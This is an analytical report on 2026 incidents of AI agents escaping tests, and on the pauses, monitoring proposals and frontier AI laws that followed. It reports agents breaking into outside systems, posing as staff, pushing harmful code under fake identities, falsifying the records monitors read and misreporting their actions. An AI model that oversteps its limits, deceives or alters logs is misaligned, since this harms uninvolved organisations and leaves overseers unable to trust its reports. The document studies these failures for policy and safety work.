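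Restrictions that OpenAI already used in its products might have prevented much of the damage. In preliminary experiments, adding the standing instructions and supporting software from its coding product could cut the rate at which the models attacked systems outside their task by more than 99%. But OpenAI designed this test after the attack, so the reduction may be smaller in situations the company did not anticipate.

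### How much outsiders could check

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, and described those agents as often unreliable. Their remit excluded the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. METR therefore could not confirm OpenAI's account of the warnings in May or judge whether its fixes would work. OpenAI did hire the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

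OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. METR said the report noted any removals that were important to its conclusions. It also acknowledged that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators had influenced some of its drafting and editing decisions. METR stood by its conclusions, but an investigator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to soften its criticism.

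A monitor that reviews whole sessions can miss misbehaviour if an agent can alter the record the monitor reads. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their commands. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings may concern different records.

METR has since called for more thorough, independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that investigators would try to trace misbehaviour to the training that caused it and check whether the developer's remedies fixed that cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

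### Similar failures elsewhere

The Hugging Face attack led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its test sessions. In July it reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a mistake gave the models access to the open internet. In September it disclosed a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Standard's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI model hacking incident during testing*, the first review had missed a set of sessions, and Anthropic discovered the case only in August.

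If each of the first three incidents took up one session, about one session in 47,000 contained one. A spot check of 1,000 sessions would have had only a 2% chance of including any of the three, so a company that reads a small sample of its records can easily miss a serious breach.

Anthropic found that its models had discounted or misread evidence that they were on the live internet, and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete their tasks. In this reverse of evaluation awareness, a model mistakes the real world for a test and may do things it would otherwise avoid.

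A small mistake in setting up a test can expose a real target. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes an evaluation in which engineers gave a fictional company a name that also belonged to a real website, and left internet access on. Most runs stayed within the simulation, but in a handful, models tried to get into the real site without instructions to do so.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July, days after OpenAI's announcement. It ran one cybersecurity test 122 times across seven models, with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. AISI found 19 actions outside the test's limits in 10 of the runs. One of these runs involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a rate of 21% for that model. One Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in a single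 sustained effort.

In the most serious case, an agent used fake identities to try to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human reviewer rejected the code. Shivam reports in *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. The behaviour had started up to three days earlier.

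Newer models have since behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. This doubt applies especially to tests that companies build from known incidents, because a newer model may recognise a famous scenario.

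Meta's case, in March, arose during ordinary internal work, not a cybersecurity test. An engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. Another employee acted on the answer, which contained a mistake. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that engineers then had unauthorised access to sensitive company and user data for almost two hours.

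### The tests on Epoch AI's website

In October, a week after Google released Gemini 4 Argon, a safety company called Trajectory Labs tested agents running on the model with an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The safeguards built into Google's public service were on. The agents could consult the website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, the benchmark that the invented problems supposedly came from.

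On 20 October about 40 agents began looking for administrator credentials on the site. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Epoch AI noticed the traffic and opened a channel through which the agents could write to its staff. In three hours the agents made 36,411 requests and sent 487 messages, in some of which they posed as Epoch AI employees. Trajectory Labs told Epoch AI about the test the next morning, and the two agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. Some agents then found the real site again, and kept finding new routes after Trajectory Labs blocked the earlier ones. As at OpenAI, they built a shared message board. Trajectory Labs suspended its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*.

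Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October and says the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI did not independently verify which models were involved. Trajectory Labs admitted it had not asked Epoch AI for permission and had relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards. It now recommends fully isolated environments for all such tests. IT之家's *谷歌 Gemini 4 Argon 安全测试失控* reports that Trajectory Labs said it had published its mistakes to help other researchers avoid them.

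Trajectory Labs' disclosure is useful and apparently voluntary. But Epoch AI had already detected the agents and could have published its own account. OpenAI was in a similar position after Hugging Face's announcement. When OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and used other websites, the company did not disclose it until Reuters reported it, according to The Standard. Voluntary disclosure is less reliable when only the developer knows what happened.

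Disclosure also changed practice less than one might hope. OpenAI had described agents escaping an isolated test in July, but Trajectory Labs still gave its agents a route to a real website in October. Google also learned of the results, but Punto Informatico's *Agenti Gemini 4 Argon possono aggirare le restrizioni* says it is not known whether the company improved its safeguards.

### From event to discovery and disclosure

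Both delays in the table run from the start of the incident. In the Hugging Face case, that is 11 July, when the agents first accessed the company's production data.

| Incident in 2026 | First to notice | Until the responsible organisation knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case, January | Anthropic, in a later review | About 7 months | About 8 months |
| Meta's in-house agent, March | Meta | About 2 hours at most | About a week, through the press |
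| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face | 9 days | 5 days for the attack; 10 for OpenAI's role |
| AISI's cybersecurity test, July | AISI | Up to 3 days | Up to 10 days |
| Trajectory Labs' test on Epoch AI, October | Epoch AI | 1 day at most | About 4 weeks |

OpenAI's nine days would be about eight weeks if counted from late May, when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. In two of the five cases, the victim noticed first. Those victims, Hugging Face and Epoch AI, are technical organisations that watch their own systems closely, and a small business or a school might not have noticed.

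The table also leaves out every incident that nobody has found or disclosed, so typical delays may be longer. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI and other developers had recorded at least tens of thousands of security incidents, most with no known real-world harm. Without the number of sessions or a common definition of an incident, the total is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave, but it suggests that the public knows about only a small fraction of the cases.

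### What the incidents say about restriction and feedback

Supporters of learning from use can make a reasonable case from these incidents. While few people had access to its long-running model, OpenAI learned things about it that its tests had missed. The Hugging Face attack was serious, but it prompted Anthropic to search its records and find breaches it might never have discovered otherwise. Mondaq's *Three Disclosures, Three Different Unintended Failures (OpenAI, Anthropic, And Now AISI)* points out that none of the incidents it compares happened in ordinary commercial use. On this view, the failures came early enough for developers to correct them before more capable agents reached millions of customers.

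But developers learned part of that lesson through incidents that harmed outsiders. Hugging Face, Epoch AI and the maintainer of the software project had not agreed to take part in anyone's test. Developers could have found most of the faults without them, by checking whether a test included impossible tasks, whether its agents could reach the internet and whether a fictional company shared its name with a real one. OpenAI's own staff had seen the most important warning sign in May. Some problems stay hidden because nobody knows what to look for, as Wentworth argued, but here people had seen the problem and had not acted on it.

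A restriction on testing and internal use could therefore have helped where a release gate could not. This fits CFG's argument that regulation should begin before release, and Christiano's point that nothing forces a company to resolve what it finds in an experiment. But full isolation can make a test underestimate a model's abilities, which can lead to a worse decision about releasing it. AISI allowed internet access because it wanted to know what an agent could do in realistic conditions.

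The delay threshold *C*/(*rH*) applies to isolating a test if *C* is the loss from making the test less realistic. If isolation prevents 90% of the expected harm, and a breach would do 100 times as much damage as the loss of realism, isolation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a breach exceeds about 1.1%. In AISI's test, agents went beyond their limits in 8% of runs. Most of those actions did little damage, so the comparison depends on how bad the worst could have been. Anyone who thinks the next such action could do lasting harm has a strong reason to isolate the test, even if the results are somewhat less informative.

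## The stops and delays of 2026

A developer whose agents break out of a test can isolate the test and continue, or stop work until it has better safeguards. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work, and the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to models it had already released. Each stop applied to one company and was narrower than the pause proposed in 2023, but they provide real examples for the debate about pausing.

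| What stopped | Who decided | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US government | 19 days |
| Training of models meant for release, August | OpenAI | Two weeks |
| OpenAI's largest planned training run, August | OpenAI | Until 28 August |
| Some training of unreleased Claude models, summer | Anthropic | Several weeks |
| Training, testing and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | OpenAI | From about 20 September; no known end date |
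| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Cancelled |
| Training of Anthropic's next model, November | Anthropic | At least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier Claude models, autumn | Anthropic | Until its misuse filters improve |

### An export order in June

In the second week of June, Anthropic widely released Claude Fable 5, a limited version of Mythos 5. It offered Mythos 5 itself to few customers because of the model's hacking ability. On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) calls the directive the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

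The government's letter did not explain its concern in detail. Aydoğan Ağlarcı (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive*, reports Anthropic's understanding that officials believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safety controls. The method they described was asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same, and that security staff used them for this every day. It had spent thousands of hours testing the safeguards with the US government, the UK's AISI and others, and it doubted that any company could prevent every bypass. It argued that if one narrow bypass justified a withdrawal, no leading developer could release a new model.

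The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). No one is known to have measured whether the suspension prevented any misuse.

Because the order came after release, it worked more like a product recall than an approval requirement. Switching off a closed model stops the harm it does, but its users can go elsewhere. Suppose a model was causing 100 cases of misuse a day before it was suspended. If 80% of its use moves to a rival model with the same failure rate, the suspension prevents only 20 cases a day. If the rival's failure rate is 25% higher, the suspension prevents none. Anthropic said that GPT-5.5 was just as useful to an attacker. It had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order probably achieved little.

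### OpenAI slows down in August

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under the company's safety rules, a model at that level can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack.

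On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave both Astra and the attack as reasons for a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. During the pause, OpenAI secured its research environments, ran more simulated attacks on them and extended its monitoring, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. Smaller training runs continued, partly to test the new safeguards before the largest run began.

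OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had started or when work would return to its usual pace. It started the largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened its protections. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first warning.

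Anthropic had also paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after break-ins by its own models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) compares that pause with OpenAI's.

### A second pause in September

During training on 20 September, an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. This happened 23 days after OpenAI started its largest run. The company had used an earlier pause partly to secure its research environments, but that work, done in August, left at least one way out. Querying a chatbot is far less harmful than breaking into another company, but one event is not enough to tell whether escapes had become rarer or less harmful.

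OpenAI responded by pausing all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself would judge when it was ready.

Two months later, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that frontier training should have no live internet access. It had restructured its research systems to cut whole clusters of computers off from the internet, and it had its strongest models continually try to escape. It also monitored every internal use of a frontier model that involved tools. These changes directly address how agents got out in July and September. OpenAI did not say how often its models escaped before and after the changes, which would measure the improvement fairly directly.

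### Safety cases before training

In a proposal published on 29 September, OpenAI also said that developers should make a safety case before starting reinforcement learning on a frontier model. California's 2026 rules call for the same kind of structured argument from robotaxi companies. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the three parts of OpenAI's proposal.

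The part on alignment is meant to avoid rewarding a model for cheating. People and AI agents would check the training tasks for flaws, and the programs that grade answers would penalise attempts to exploit them. Those programs would not be given the model's written reasoning, because a model that loses points for bad intentions may learn to stop writing them down. Developers would also track how often a model recognised that it was being tested, and set a rate at which training had to stop.

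To strengthen containment, developers would use partly trained versions of the new model to attack their own isolated environments, then close the gaps they found. Monitoring would rely on records that agents could not alter. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack had falsified their records.

A live monitor would alert staff and automatically pause a run before it did harm. A monitor that misses very few dangerous actions will also raise many false alarms. Anthropic found one breach in about 47,000 sessions in its own tests. At that rate, a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless sessions would raise about 470 false alarms for every real breach. Staff who see that many may start to dismiss alerts, as OpenAI's on-call staff did with a genuine one in June.

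OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admitted that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, but by November OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release. This requirement puts the burden of proof on the developer from the start, while a conditional pause does so only once someone finds danger. However, OpenAI writes the safety case itself, and its own advisory group may review it, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

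### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its next model. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes the newspaper's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra about which actions it had taken and more prone to going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the September pause.

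In this case, a test before release found a fault, and OpenAI cancelled the launch. After an earlier update made GPT-4o too flattering, the company had promised that a model's bad behaviour could block its launch. The cancellation is some evidence that it kept that promise.

Because customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, cancelling the release prevented only the additional harm the new model would have caused. If the old model misreported its actions in one task per 1,000 and the new one in two, cancelling would have prevented one case per 1,000 tasks. The losses from cancelling were also limited because customers still had Astra, and OpenAI hoped to train later models from the same base. Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. His explanation fits Zuckerberg's argument about incentives, but that argument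 applies only to failures that customers notice.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic had planned to start pretraining its next frontier model in November. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that the company had moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay if safety and security had not improved enough by then. He said the decision was not prompted by an incident or a credible concern about one.

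Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had meanwhile moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also set up restricted computing clusters to make its model weights harder to steal, and was replacing outside software with its own.

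Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, programs that detect misuse. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that some launches were delayed as a result. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* adds that the company postponed full internal use of one frontier model.

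Postponing internal use matters because the developer's staff can still use the model if only public release is delayed. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying public release unless the developer also delays development and internal use. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already made a similar argument. Like CFG, it also warned of model theft, which Anthropic's restricted clusters address.

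Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that only Anthropic knew the original date and will decide when its safeguards are ready. It also notes that the company disclosed a delay of "more than a month" as a risk to investors in its share prospectus on 26 October. A false statement there could bring legal trouble, so the blogger accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The delay was shorter than an earlier one. Amodei had said that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

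Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Tech Trenches cautions that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise does not show that the market rewarded the delay.

### How much slower is a six-week delay?

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. On 5 November it reported that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for around 80% of the increase. Tech Trenches says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

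At twice the earlier pace, six weeks of lost work equals twelve weeks at the old pace, or between about eight and eighteen weeks across METR's range. But even if Anthropic had lost all progress for six weeks, a year at the doubled pace would still bring about 1.8 times as much progress as the year before. Anthropic lost less than that because it kept improving models it had already pretrained. It released two of these, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

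Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still opposes a full pause. He calls it infeasible and undesirable because he thinks that AI has great benefits, that it can be developed safely, and that authoritarian states might build it first if others paused. He wants developers to slow down instead, particularly where they use AI to build better AI.

### The 14-day wait

In recursive self-improvement, AI models help build more capable models, which then help build their own successors. If they ever did this without people, each generation could arrive faster than the last. A misaligned model could also pass on its faults. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* points out that a capable model could sabotage the code researchers use in experiments, or hide inconvenient results, without attracting attention.

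After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now waits 14 days before using it for research that would make future models more capable. Staff may use the model for alignment, security and safety work as soon as the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend.

Researchers can still use the previous model during the wait, so the loss depends on how much better the new one is. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, then in a wait of *w* days researchers do work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model. The time lost is therefore

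*w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

| Speed of research with the new model, compared with the old | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times as fast | 1.3 days lost | 5.5 | 8.2 |
| Twice as fast | 7 | 30 | 45 |
| 10 times as fast | 12.6 | 54 | 81 |

The downside of a wait is small while models improve gradually and much larger if they start to improve abruptly, which is when people most need time to study them. A wait also limits how many generations of models can each build the next. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four.

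The exemption for safety work is the hardest part to enforce. A better way of training models to follow instructions, for instance, may make them both safer and more useful, and Anthropic decides for itself how to classify such research. A developer might also divide one large advance into several too small to trigger the wait, or give research tasks to a partly trained version before the wait begins. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay does not specify whether anyone checks that the 14 days are observed or logs which projects used the new model.

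Outside evaluators could do that checking from inside the company. Anthropic has begun to let some in, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* says that AI companies, partly to protect trade secrets, have not given them the full employee-like access that Anthropic and OpenAI had promised.

Everyone knows when a fixed period ends, but it ends even if researchers have learned nothing. Anthropic took about seven months to discover its fourth break-in, more than twice the longest wait Amodei proposes. A safety case has to contain evidence but doesn't have to take any set time, so a confident or careless developer could finish one in a week. Amodei's proposal for Congress partly combines the two by setting a minimum wait that an agency can lengthen.

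### Did the stops halt safety research?

Belrose expected a pause to deprive alignment researchers of stronger models to study. That did not happen in August, when OpenAI paused its larger runs but continued smaller ones and used them to test its safeguards. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic's staff moves are more specific evidence of such a shift. At both companies, researchers could still work with models far more capable than GPT-4.

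The September pause supports her argument more strongly, because it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training. Researchers could not easily study how the most capable models behaved as agents while those models were not allowed to act. OpenAI says it used the time for safety and security work, but much of that could have been engineering that does not require running the model, such as closing network gaps.

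These cases do not test Belrose's objection to a long, general ban on training, because the stops lasted weeks and covered only part of each company's work. The hardware overhang was also small. By her formula, six weeks of falling chip prices would give Anthropic about 3% more computing power for the same money when it restarts.

The two companies may also have moved less effort to safety than their announcements suggest. Neither disclosed what share of its computing power went to safety before and during its pause. An employee who moves from training models to securing them may take months to become useful, and may move back when training resumes.

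### What rivals released in the meantime

Other companies did not stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's August slowdown with Meta's approach. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the escape that led to OpenAI's second pause. thezvi argued that cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra left Anthropic far enough ahead to hold back its best models until the end of the year, but Anthropic released new versions of Fable and Mythos in November.

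Google was the most active. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these ranks first on an index of coding agents. According to Constantin, on 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress.

One company's pause did not stop the best available models from improving, but rivals do not seem to have sped up in response. Opus 5.5 came out before OpenAI's September pause was public, and Google had almost certainly been developing its models for months. To test this properly, researchers would need to compare rivals' release dates, spending and safety testing with their plans from before the pause, which companies rarely publish.

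A short delay may still change who is ahead. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese companies. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead over Chinese companies. OpenAI said its September pause hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow similar standards.

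On 30 November OpenAI cited that cost in arguing for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold of capability, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model has a perplexity of 8 if the geometric average of the probabilities it gives to each correct next word is one in eight, and better models score lower. Perplexity scores are hard to compare unless everyone uses the same text, and like Epoch AI's index they measure general ability rather than any particular danger. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* says OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations, and that the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor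 the models.

### Faults fixed and harm prevented

Anthropic's total of 18,000 repairs shows how much work was done, but not how many of the faults an attacker could have used, how many remain, or how quickly new code adds others. A thief needs only one working route to the weights. The last few thousand repairs may have reduced the risk much less than the first few thousand, a pattern Littlewood and Strigini found in other software.

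Anthropic could estimate how many faults it missed by having a second team search a copy of its systems from before the repairs. If that team found 1,000 faults and 900 were already among the 18,000 from the first search, the first search probably found about 90% of all the faults, which would leave around 2,000. This assumes the two teams worked independently and all faults were equally easy to find. Both teams would probably miss the hardest ones, so the number left would be higher.

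Running the same tests before and after a pause would give better evidence of reduced harm. OpenAI could measure the share of agent sessions that leave their permitted environment. Anthropic could measure how often hired attackers reach the model weights and what share of dangerous requests its classifiers miss. The classifier test would not need to be large. At a 5% miss rate, 200 attempts would give about a 90% chance of finding between 5 and 15 failures. Measuring the escape rate would take far more work. A company would need about 141,000 sessions without an escape, roughly as many as Anthropic reviewed in July, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one session in 47,000 contains one.

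## Frontier AI laws: California, the European Union and the federal proposals

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly decided for themselves when to stop and restart work. The first laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, leave those decisions to the companies. California and the European Union mainly require developers to assess their models' risks, take or describe precautions, and report serious failures. Since the break-ins of summer 2026, officials and several AI leaders have proposed letting a government block a model's release and, in some proposals, its training.

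### What California requires

Governor Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

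A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must review it every year. The law defines these roughly as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft. Before releasing a new or substantially changed model, the developer must publish a report on its abilities, intended uses and risk assessments. Every three months, the developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally.

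Every developer the law covers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These developers also must not punish certain employees for telling the authorities or their managers about a catastrophic danger, and those employees can sue if they are punished. Only the state attorney general can enforce the other duties.

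Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the changes removed whistleblower protection for contractors, made the internal-use summaries confidential, and required some kinds of incident to be reported only if they cause harm. The changes also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

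### What the European Union requires

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. According to Libnanews's summary, Article 55 requires developers to test these models with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the models and the computers they run on, and report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply.

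| Duty | Law | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | California | Restricts a developer only as far as its own promises go |
| Publish a report before release | California | Informs the public; nobody has to approve the model |
| Summarise the risks of internal use | California | Informs the state only |
| Test the model and reduce its risks | EU | Restricts development and release |
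| Secure the model and its computers | EU | Restricts development |
| Report serious incidents | Both | Feeds information back |
| Protect whistleblowers | California | Feeds information back from inside the company |

Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act requires developers to get approval before releasing a model. A developer could publish a framework with modest promises, keep them all and comply with SB 53. That makes SB 53 closer to the federal order requiring companies to report self-driving car crashes than to drug approval. The EU law restricts developers more, because a company that tests badly or leaves a serious risk in place can break the law even if it discloses this. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to SB 53, and Illinois's also provides for audits.

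### SB 53 after a year

A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) assessed California's approach for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. It describes an "evidence dilemma" over whether to regulate early or wait, much like Collingridge's dilemma of control. SB 53 is meant to ease the evidence dilemma by producing evidence. Companies choose their own precautions and disclose their reasons, and the government checks their claims.

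The Carnegie report calls the law a critical first step and says California still needs to build up its supply of capable evaluators, make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement. Several contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law. One writer now works at Anthropic, another at the state office that receives incident reports, and one adviser at OpenAI.

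Nobody appears to have measured whether SB 53 has reduced harm. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, said in February 2026 that it was too soon to judge (Broadband Breakfast, *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, 2026). The number of reported incidents will not be public until 2027, when the state starts publishing anonymised totals (McGuireWoods, 2025). The individual reports are exempt from the state's public-records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law*, 2025).

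The totals will be hard to interpret. Suppose companies reported 20 incidents in one year and 15 in the next. The difference has a standard error of about 6 (the square root of 35), so a fall of five could easily be due to chance. Distinguishing a 25% fall from chance would take over 100 reports in the first year, and the comparison would still be valid only if use of the models and companies' willingness to report stayed the same.

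The effect on companies' behaviour is only slightly clearer. Before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) reported that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford group regularly reported incidents, so a legal duty could increase reporting considerably. Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its existing safety policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company may write one document for the law and follow another. After its agents' escapes, OpenAI made larger changes that SB 53 did not require, such as cutting its research computers off from the internet.

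SB 53 may also not have fully covered the year's best-known failure, the attack on Hugging Face. The law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and the attack caused neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, so OpenAI may have had to report some of what its agents did. In September 2026, Newsom ordered a review of the law that would consider adding "loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack" to the definition of a critical incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

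A broader definition would have made little difference to how quickly the public learned of OpenAI's role, since the company admitted it the day after finding the evidence. It could have mattered more for the warning signs of late May. With a 15-day deadline, the state would have received a report by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack. But California had no power to stop the tests, so the report would have helped only if it had led OpenAI to act. A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't help when nobody has noticed the failure, as with Anthropic's fourth break-in.

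### Who checks the companies

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so the attorney general has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and suspicion. This gap is most serious when companies use models internally, because customers cannot notice false statements about that use. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found little guidance on what companies should report about internal use. It recommends covering what the model can do, how staff use it, what safeguards apply and who is responsible for decisions.

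California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires developers to be audited. One makes auditors register with the state, and the other creates a voluntary credential for "independent verification organizations". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* says the rules prohibit auditors from checking their own earlier work or having a financial interest that would impair their judgement.

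The developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who was behind both laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that these contracts can create a conflict of interest (*‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026). METR faced a similar conflict at OpenAI, where its wish to be invited back affected some of its editing. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026), the technology writer Ben Lorica compares private AI testers to credit rating agencies, which gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities while the banks selling them paid the fees. Developers could instead pay into a public fund, and an agency could assign the auditors.

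### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

The laws so far treat a developer as if it worked alone, but a hospital may buy a program from a software firm that built it on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to study how a rule for either the software firm or the model developer affects the other.

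Their model has two players, a maker of general-purpose AI and a specialist that adapts it for a particular market. The game has four steps:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the maker, the specialist or both.
2. The maker decides how much to invest in the model's safety and performance.
3. The specialist sees the result and decides how much to add.
4. They sell the product and share the revenue, which rises with both safety and performance.

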